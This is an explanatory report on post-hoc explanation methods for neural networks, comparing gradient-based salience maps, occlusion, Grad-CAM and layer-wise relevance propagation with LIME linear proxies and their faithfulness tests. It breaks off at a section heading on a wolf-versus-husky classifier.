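# Salience maps and linear proxy models: two ways to explain a neural network's decision, and what each promises

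## What salience maps and linear proxies are, and what each claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The settings of that arithmetic are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer, and the chain is usually too long for anyone to follow. A post-hoc explanation attempts to explain why one input led to one output. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how the network makes its prediction first and a separate procedure then constructs the explanation. This lets engineers keep an accurate network that nobody designed to be readable. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from the explanation method and not from the model, so it may not match what the model did.

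Salience maps and linear proxies are two common kinds of post-hoc explanation. A salience map (also spelled "saliency map") scores how much each part of one input mattered to the network's output, and usually shows the scores as a heat map over the picture or text. A linear proxy is a weighted sum that approximates the network near one input.

### The score, the linear model and the gradient

Both kinds of explanation start from the score function f, which maps an input to the number the model outputs for one class or answer. For a photo classifier, f(x) might be 0.92 for "cat" on photograph x. The class stays fixed when someone evaluates f on an altered copy of the input, so if hiding an ear makes the network answer "fox", f still gives the number for "cat". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) spell out this convention in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation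 Faithfulness*.

A linear model is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is any part of the input that gets its own number. For example, a credit score might equal 2 × income + 0.5 × years in the job − 3 × missed payments. One more missed payment lowers the score by 3 for every applicant, and the weights fully explain the score.

The gradient is the list of rates at which f changes as each input value changes by a very small amount. For f(x) = x², the rate at x = 1 is 2, so moving x from 1 to 1.01 raises f by about 0.02. In the credit formula, the gradient is the weights (2, 0.5, −3), which are the same for every applicant. In a deep network, the gradient generally differs from input to input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats it as a deep network's natural counterpart to a linear model's coefficients.

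These methods typically return an attribution, a list with one number per feature. Many also need a baseline, a reference input that represents a feature's absence. For photographs, the baseline is usually an all-black image.

### How a 2018 survey divided the field

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a standard source for dividing explanation methods by what they explain. Explanations of *processing* describe why an input led to an output, and the survey compares them to a trace of a program's execution. Explanations of *representation* describe what information the network holds in its layers or single neurons, which is more like inspecting a program's data structures. A third group is networks built to explain themselves, for instance by writing a "because" sentence next to each answer.

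Salience maps and linear proxies both explain a network's processing, which is hard to explain because there is so much of it. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image. A list of them all would be completely accurate but too long to be useful. Gilpin and colleagues see two ways to shorten the explanation, which are to build a simpler model that behaves like the original or to highlight the small portion of the computation that is most relevant.

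The survey lists four techniques under processing:

- *Linear proxy models.* The example is LIME, which probes a model on altered copies of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results.
- *Decision trees.* A method such as DeepRED converts a deep network into a tree of simple tests. The trees can follow the network closely, but they can also grow very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.
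- *Automatic rule extraction.* Some of these methods derive if-then rules neuron by neuron. Others ignore the inside of the network and look for rules that connect inputs to outputs.
- *Salience mapping.* The example is occlusion, which covers one portion of the input after another and records which coverings change the output. Someone with access to the parameters can get a map more cheaply by computing the gradient. Since gradients can miss important aspects of how information flows through a network, later methods pass other quantities back through the layers.

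The survey bases its contrast on the fact that the first three techniques each produce a model. A linear proxy makes predictions, so a user can run it on an input and score its answer against the network's. The user can also measure its complexity, for example by counting its nonzero weights. With both measurements, the user can see how much agreement is lost by using five weights instead of fifty, and can benchmark competing methods on the same scale. Gilpin and colleagues name this as the attraction of the approach.

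A salience map does not directly predict the network's output, and researchers have often judged such maps by eye. If a map is supposed to show what the network is sensitive to, a better test is to cover each part of the image in turn, measure how much the output changes, and check how well the map correlates with those measurements. This procedure is slow, but it can show that a map is wrong. The survey's evaluation criteria include comparing proxies with the original model and testing salience maps on this kind of "substitute task". The survey also lists two criteria that can apply to either: whether the explanation exposes a bias the tester already knows about, and how people rate or use it.

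*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly the same distinction, based on how explanations can be measured. If an explanation is a function, any ordinary measure of fit can be used to compare it with the network. A list of attributions alone can't be used to compute an output from an input. A common workaround is to keep the features with high attributions, reset the rest to the baseline and run the result through the network f, but then the network makes the prediction and the list only determines which features are kept.

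### Two promises

The contrast becomes easier to test as a pair of sentences.

- *The importance promise:* "These parts mattered."
- *The prediction promise:* "If you change these parts, the output will change by about this much."

Readers usually take a salience map to show which parts of the input matter to the model's score, and a linear proxy to predict how the score changes when the input does. We can test importance by hiding the highlighted parts and checking whether the score falls. One standard measure, comprehensiveness, is the original score f(x) minus the score with those parts removed. We can test prediction by comparing predicted and actual drops in the score. If a perturbation I subtracts some amount from each input value, the drop predicted from the attribution φ is φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity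 is the average squared difference between the two over many perturbations, so lower is better.

An explanation can meet the importance promise but not the prediction promise. In an invented example, a network gives a film review a score of 0.90 for "negative", and an explanation assigns 0.6 to the word "dreadful" and 0.1 to "plot". Deleting "dreadful" lowers the score by 0.3, and deleting "plot" lowers it by 0.05. The importance promise holds because the explanation ranks the words correctly, but the prediction promise fails because both predicted drops are twice the actual ones. Multiplying the attributions by ten would not change the ranking or the result of any test that only deletes the top-ranked words, but the predicted drop for "dreadful" would then be 6, in a score that cannot exceed 1.

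A forecast that works for faint changes in brightness may be useless for blacking out half the picture, so the prediction promise is not necessarily the stronger one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They also sort eight published measures into groups, two of which match the promises: "correspondence", where the attributions should predict or track changes in the score, and "dependence", where disturbing the identified features should change the score.

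The measures in their remaining group test whether the highlighted parts are enough by themselves to keep the score high, or whether the score holds steady when the other parts change. If a photograph contains two cats, covering one may barely lower the score, while showing only that one may keep it high. That cat is sufficient for the answer but not necessary, so whether it "mattered" depends on which of the two the reader means.

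The numbers alone do not settle such questions. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the same attribution can serve as a forecast, a ranking or a selection of features, and that the answer has to depend on how people use it. Their example is consumer credit, where a US lender that refuses an applicant must give the "principal reasons". These must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the official interpretation of the rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So the reasons have to satisfy something like the importance promise. An applicant who wants to know how far the score would move with one fewer missed payment needs an explanation that satisfies the prediction promise, and a perfectly accurate list of reasons may not do that.

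### Faithfulness, and on which inputs

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. So the fact that an explanation is persuasive or useful is not evidence that it is faithful.

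Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They propose instead to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or for particular groups of similar inputs.

A claim that a linear approximation is faithful to a function has to include the neighbourhood where it holds. For example, the linear approximation to x² at x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = 1.1, the approximation gives 1.2 and the function gives 1.21, but at x = 3 they give 5 and 9.

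With images and text, the neighbourhood is a set or distribution of altered copies of the input, and someone has to choose its width. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes this width an explicit parameter, σ, for inputs whose features are either on or off. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 the probability is 50%, so every possible input is equally likely. At σ = 2 it is about 88%, so a typical copy of an input with 100 features has about 12 of them flipped. As σ grows, the distribution concentrates around the original. A fidelity score, which measures how well a proxy's outputs agree with the model's, can be excellent at one value of σ and poor at another. *ABLE* (2025) requires a local model to match the target in the "immediate vicinity" of the input, which is reasonable, but the match can't be measured until someone chooses the size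 of that vicinity.

Tests of the importance promise also depend on the choice of baseline, which replaces whatever the tester hides. Subhash and colleagues stress that this choice significantly affects the result. With a black baseline, for example, hiding a part of the photograph that is already black changes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an image full of blanked-out pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. A large drop after hiding the highlighted region is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless hiding other regions of the same size lowers the score less.

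### The two meanings of "completeness"

"Completeness" has two meanings in this literature. Gilpin and colleagues use it to mean how accurately an explanation describes the system, and they consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses the word in much the same way, with fidelity as one of the measures. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to mean that the attributions add up to f at the input minus f at the baseline. If the cat photograph scores 0.92 and the black image 0.02, the attributions must total 0.90. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that this property is also called "efficiency" and "local accuracy".

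Neither meaning implies the other. A method could assign the whole 0.90 to one background pixel, and the sum would be exact even though the description would be worthless. Conversely, the slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, which is exactly right for very small changes, but multiplying it by the distance from a baseline of 0 gives 2, when the function has risen by only 1.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) uses "completeness" in another sense, for how much of the model's behaviour an explanation describes, and calls the explanation's truthfulness "correctness". *Unifying VXAI* (2025) finds the two too closely linked to measure separately and combines them under "fidelity". In the rest of this report, *sum property* refers to the equation, and *faithfulness* refers to how accurately an explanation describes the model, always with the inputs and the measure specified.

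### Where occlusion and gradients belong

The 2018 taxonomy classifies occlusion and input gradients as salience methods and puts LIME in a separate category. Later surveys keep some version of this distinction. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) divides post-hoc techniques into "metric-based" ones, such as saliency maps, and "distillation-based" ones, which approximate the model with a simpler one. But it also describes saliency maps as capturing only linearised relationships, which sounds much like a description of a linear proxy. Sarpong and Commey group occlusion with LIME because both alter the input and observe the score.

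Whether a method is classified as a salience map or a linear proxy matters because it determines which tests people think to run. If the numbers in a gradient map are the weights of a linear approximation, someone can run that approximation and score it like any other proxy, so the map should also be judged by how well it predicts the network's output. The following cases examine this idea, starting with the gradient map of an image classifier and later covering a result that rewrites eight methods, some salience maps and some linear proxies, as linear approximations.

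## The gradient map of an image classifier

A gradient map shows, for each pixel of a photograph, how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed it for large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), using a network they had trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. To rank pixels by their influence on the score, they built a linear approximation of the network.

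### A linear model of one photograph

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" begins with a linear classifier. Its score for a class is S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values, wᵀI is the sum of those values with weights w, and b is a constant called the intercept. The size of a pixel's weight is then a reasonable measure of its importance.

A deep network's score does not follow a single set of weights. Near one particular photograph I₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curved function with the straight one that has the same value and the same slopes at that point. The line 2x − 1, which approximates x² near x = 1, is a Taylor expansion of this kind. For the network it gives

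S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

S is the score function f before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The intercept must be S(I₀) − wᵀI₀ for the approximation to be exact at the photograph I₀. The right-hand side is a linear proxy, so anyone can measure how closely its predictions match the network's.

Computing w takes one pass of backpropagation, which starts at the output and multiplies rates of change together, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If one layer triples its input and the next doubles the result, backpropagation starts with 2 and multiplies by 3, so the output changes six times as much as the input. Engineers also use backpropagation in training, to work out how to adjust the network's weights. For a gradient map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the pixels.

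A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so w has three weights per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of these weights and keep the largest of the three. These numbers, arranged in rows and columns, form the salience map. For each published picture, they averaged ten maps computed on ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph.

### What the picture leaves out

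Two invented pixels show how much information disappears in that last step.

| | Red weight | Green weight | Blue weight | Value on the map | Predicted change in score if all three channels rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.14 |
| Pixel B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.33 |

The map ranks A above B, but the linear approximation predicts that brightening B will move the score more than twice as far as brightening A, and in the opposite direction. Both results come from the same six weights, but a reader needs the weights themselves to make the prediction. The map alone shows that A contains the most sensitive colour value, but not which way the score would move.

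Dropping the sign can be justified. A negative weight means that darkening the pixel raises the score, as we would expect on a black cat, so it isn't evidence against "cat". Losing the intercept also matters little, because the score at the original photograph and the weights are enough to predict the score nearby. Losing the scale matters more, because software usually stretches a map so that its largest value appears white, whether that value is 0.01 or 10. Two maps can then look equally intense even when one score barely responds to its pixels and the other responds strongly.

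So the method computes the linear approximation it would need to predict the score, but outputs only a ranking of pixels. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the map could be used to locate the object. They did not measure how well the approximation predicted the score on altered photographs, or how far from I₀ it held.

### Finding the object

The test was the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an annual image-recognition contest. An entry names up to five classes for a photograph and draws a box for each, and it succeeds if at least one has both the right class and a box in the right place. Since a gradient map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, Simonyan and colleagues used colour to find the rest. They took the photograph's colours at the brightest 5% of the map's pixels as examples of the object, and those at the dimmest 30% as examples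 of the background. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of object.

This procedure failed on 46.4% of the test photographs, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner. The winner was trained on photographs with boxes drawn on them, while the network behind the gradient maps was trained only on class labels. The same team's entry a year earlier, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0%. The discovery in 2013 was that a network never trained to locate objects still contained a good deal of information about where they were.

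The localisation result is weak evidence that the map is faithful. People drew the reference boxes by looking at the photographs, so the boxes would be the same for any network. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and fails the test, while a program that outlines the most prominent object without using the network could pass. Some of the success here is also due to GraphCut, which takes its colours from the photograph, and some of the failure is due to the classifier, which left the right class out of its five guesses for 17.7% of validation photographs.

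### Covering the picture piece by piece

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier uses the object or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the classifier at every position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The map of those probabilities is an occlusion map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel, so the strongest internal signal alone would have pointed to the wrong part.

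Occlusion replaces a whole patch of the image, whereas the gradient describes the effect of extremely faint changes. Each number on an occlusion map is a measured change in the output, so it correctly predicts the effect of placing that square in that position. The same guarantee doesn't apply to other changes. For example, with the two cats from the previous section, adding up the entries for each cat can badly underestimate the effect of covering both.

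The grey square is one choice of baseline. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixels instead. The other drawback is the amount of computation. Sliding the square through a grid of 25 by 25 positions takes 625 runs of the network, while a gradient map takes one run forwards and one backwards.

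### An earlier method that measured its own fit

Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, whose 2009 paper *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* explained a decision by the gradient of the class probability. Some of the classifiers they wanted to explain returned only a label, such as "two" or "eight", and so had no usable gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a stand-in and took its gradient.

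The stand-in was a Parzen window classifier, which works like a vote among known examples. The original classifier first labels a set of points. The stand-in's probability for class c at a new point x is then

p(c | x) = (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over the points labelled c) / (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all points),

where k is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby points more say than distant ones. Its one adjustable setting is the width of the bell, and Baehrens and colleagues chose the width at which the stand-in best reproduced the original's labels. On handwritten twos and eights, the stand-in and the original disagreed on 2% of the test digits.

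This method belongs to both of the families in the 2018 survey. Like a proxy method, it fits a model with simpler behavior and reports a fidelity score. Like a salience method, it returns one number per pixel. The fidelity score measures only how often the two models' labels match over a whole test set. Two models can agree on every label even if one's probability changes gradually across the border between classes and the other's jumps. The map shows the proxy's gradient, and its steepness depends on the chosen width.

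Baehrens and colleagues also kept the gradient's signs and used them to make predictions. They altered each digit in equal steps along its gradient, towards the other class, and printed the results. Many twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, but some of the eights never became twos.

Another of their experiments shows why the sign of the gradient matters. A model that did supply probabilities predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, based on counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful came near the top, and five known to counteract the harm had an average rank of 138. Taking absolute values, as in the 2013 map, would have moved the protective substructures up among the harmful ones.

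They acknowledged a general weakness of gradients. Where the probability peaks, the gradient is zero for every feature, including the one that decides the class. The same problem occurs wherever a score has levelled off, and a later method, integrated gradients, was designed to address it.

### Changing what travels backwards

Plain gradient maps look grainy, and most of the methods that followed changed the backward pass to get a clearer or more meaningful picture. Several of the changes concern the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Networks contain thousands of ReLUs, and the backward pass needs a rule for how each one treats the signal coming back from the layer above.

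Let x be the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward and R the signal returning from above. The three rules are:

- Plain backpropagation passes R if x > 0, and otherwise passes 0.
- DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus built to show what input pattern had excited a given neuron, passes R if R > 0, and otherwise passes 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes R if x > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise passes 0.

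Four ReLUs with invented values show the difference.

| Forward input x | Returning signal R | Plain backpropagation | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had built a network without max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small region. DeconvNet relies on a record of where those largest values were, and without it DeconvNet gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp ones. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient. At every ReLU the rule discards whatever would have lowered the neuron's activity, so the final numbers aren't the weights of any linear approximation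 to the network, and predictions can't be recovered from them as they can from a plain gradient map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, say that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation can show negative influence, which they call a clear drawback.

A different problem led to Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for either animal. They showed such pictures to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each one depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An existing method, class activation mapping, did separate the classes, but it worked only on networks with a particular final stage, so other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained.

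Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. In a typical network of the time, this layer held several hundred 14 by 14 grids of numbers called feature maps. Each responds to some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and records roughly where it is. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a location where their values are 4 and 3 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A location where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which becomes 0. Grad-CAM then enlarges the resulting grid to cover the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers above, so Grad-CAM also starts from a linear approximation, though only of the last part of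 the network.

In a test of faithfulness that used occlusion maps as the reference, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps over 2,510 photographs, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Both correlations are low, and a reader could not use a Grad-CAM map to guess the occlusion map in any detail. On localisation, Grad-CAM had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for the 2013 gradient method on the same network.

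Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to a person, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "dog" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still located the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, which it is for someone who wants to locate dogs. But accurate localisation is limited as evidence of why the network answered "airliner", because a map can locate the dog correctly even when the network gives "dog" almost no probability.

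Layer-wise relevance propagation does not use the gradient. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) object that the slope of f at x has no direct relationship to the value f(x). A network can classify an image with high confidence at a point where the score is nearly flat. The researchers wanted instead to divide the score among the pixels so that the shares add up to f(x).

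The division starts at the output, whose relevance is f(x), and moves down one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its inputs contributed 3, −1 and 2, for a total of 4, they receive 6, −2 and 4, which again total 8. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so practical versions add a small constant ε to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. The constant and the fixed offsets inside neurons absorb some of the relevance, so the total is only approximately f(x).

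This property resembles the sum property, except that it doesn't subtract a baseline, and it guarantees just as little. Bach and colleagues themselves construct a rule for a linear classifier in which the shares add up exactly but all have the same sign, so every input appears to support the answer.

The break with gradients was also smaller than it looked. Wang and colleagues report that the ε version, ignoring the numerical stabiliser, equals the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor. In the credit formula from the previous section, the gradient for missed payments is −3 for everybody. Gradient times input is −6 for an applicant who missed two payments and 0 for one who missed none. The −3 is the change in score that one more missed payment would cause, and the −6 is the part of the first applicant's present score that is due to missed payments.

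### How gradient maps are used and judged now

Gradient and activation maps remain in use because they are fast to produce. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends them for rapid inspection and debugging, since anyone with access to the network's weights can produce one in a few backward passes. It also gives the standard warning, based on experiments with randomised networks, that an attractive map may not reflect what the network has learned.

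Plain gradient maps remain noisy. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, is one remedy. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, look at the network instead. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(wᵀx), they prove that moving the input from x to x′ changes the gradient map by at most

(largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖,

where the bars denote length. Curvature is also what makes a linear approximation go wrong, so a map that changes a lot under slight noise is a sign that its linear approximation holds only very close to the input.

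Bhusal and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels, raising a standard index of concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. It also reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% and made the maps change more relative to changes in the output. Blurring an internal layer during training reversed much of this increase on pictures of clothing but hardly any of it on CIFAR-10. In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how plausible the maps seem to people, and the cleaner maps describe a different and less accurate network.

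Researchers have also started to separate the two questions that the 2013 test combined. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) gives each map one score for faithfulness, by masking patches in order of their salience and tracking the network's confidence, and another for localisation, by comparing the map with annotated parts of the object. The two can conflict. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a variant called Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that fitted tightly around the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When the researchers showed the network only the Grad-CAM++ region, its confidence fell by an average of 97.4% over 200 images. They conclude that the network was using the whole hand and that the neater map was less faithful.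 Part of the fall may be because such a small region leaves little of the picture visible.

Masking tests have a weakness too, because their results can depend on how the patches are masked. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a classifier of breast MRI scans. They removed patches from the most to the least salient and computed the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, six versions of gradient-based methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as removing patches in random order (0.355). When they instead made the network ignore the patches, random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. They trust the second test more, since black patches produce scans unlike any the network has seen. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans,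 so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

They also averaged each method's maps over all three diagnoses, to compare them fairly with methods that cannot single out a class. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, most of the way to the random score. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from using the class to be explained. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, whereas the original discards negative totals, so some of the decline may come from losing the sign.

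## LIME and the wolf classifier that looked for snow

A gradient map describes the effect of very small changes, but people usually ask about larger ones, such as what the network would have answered without the dog's face or a certain word. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to answer such questions. LIME is the 2018 survey's example of a linear proxy method. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the model, so it works on a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a program whose workings are secret. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025.

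### How LIME builds a proxy

1. *Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise.* For text, these are words. For a photograph, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each piece becomes an on/off feature, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, whatever features the model itself uses.
2. *Make altered copies.* LIME picks at random how many pieces to draw, and then which ones to keep. It deletes the missing words or turns the missing superpixels grey.
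3. *Run the model.* Each altered copy z gets a score f(z).
4. *Weight the copies by closeness to the original x.* The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
5. *Fit a linear model g.* LIME looks for the feature weights that make the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as possible, where z′ is the on/off description of z. At most K of the feature weights may differ from zero.

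The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refit the weights of the remaining features. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one photograph for Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

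In an invented example, a model gives the review "not good" a score of 0.95 for "negative", "not" alone 0.50, "good" alone 0.05 and an empty review 0.50. No weighted sum can match all four scores, because "good" raises the score by 0.45 after "not" and lowers it by 0.45 without it. The table shows the best fit for three kernel widths. Each fit uses every copy once, adds a constant to the sum and takes the number of missing words as D². The fidelity score, R², is 1 when the proxy reproduces the model's scores exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting their average.

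| Kernel | Importance of a copy with one word missing | Importance of a copy with both missing | Proxy's weight for "not" | Proxy's weight for "good" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The model is the same in every row, yet "good" goes from irrelevant to fairly important. The narrow kernel has the best R², but its proxy predicts a score of −0.24 for the empty review, which the model scores at 0.50. That error hardly affects R² because the empty review has a weight of only 0.01. So the fidelity score means little to a user who doesn't know which copies it covers.

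### The claim of local fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", which is the prediction promise restricted to similar inputs. Since LIME returns a model, anyone can test the promise by running it. The documentation of their Python package, lime, gives an example in which a random forest assigns an online post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the post's header, weights of 0.14 and 0.12. The proxy therefore predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without them, and the forest's actual output is close to that.

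A linear proxy that predicts the model's output correctly once may be wrong the next time. LIME returns the best-fitting weighted sum it can find, even when that sum fits poorly. The vignette for the R version of lime calls local linearity a "(big) assumption" that the 2016 paper does not justify, though it describes the assumption as generally sound. The assumption is easier to defend for tiny changes to the input of a smooth function than for deleting half the words of a review.

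Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed to estimate each explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies and "present this information to the user". LIME also fits the explanation to these copies, so the estimate can be too optimistic.

### Tests on models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of readable model, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, which they trained to sort reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative. Because the models were readable, the researchers knew which words each one had used for a review, at most ten. LIME listed ten words per review and found over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

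The comparison methods did worse than LIME. The Parzen method of Baehrens and colleagues, described in the previous section, had low recall overall. Another method, which deleted words one at a time, did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect words that have no effect when removed alone.

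Recall only measures whether the right words are in the list, so this experiment supports the importance promise but doesn't test the prediction promise. Logistic regression is also already close to a linear model, so it is an easy case for a linear proxy.

A second experiment did use the proxy to make predictions. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and called a model's answer untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user guessed which answers were untrustworthy by removing the same words from LIME's proxy and checking whether the proxy's answer changed. Across four types of model and both sets of reviews, LIME gave the best balance between trusting too much and trusting too little. This is evidence that the proxies often predict how the model will classify an altered review, although the experiment didn't measure how far their scores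 were from the model's.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussions. It was right on 94% of posts held out from training. But LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere.

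To measure how useless the first classifier was, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers showed online workers side-by-side explanations of both classifiers, with six words for each of six posts, and asked which would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier with every explanation method, and better with LIME than with the method that deletes words one at a time. Since the simpler method also worked well, workers probably needed only a list of influential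 words for most of this decision, not an accurate forecast of the score.

In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words to delete from the original classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each round. The three rounds took under 11 minutes in all. Using LIME with a procedure for choosing varied example posts, the workers removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen them.

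### Wolves, huskies and snow

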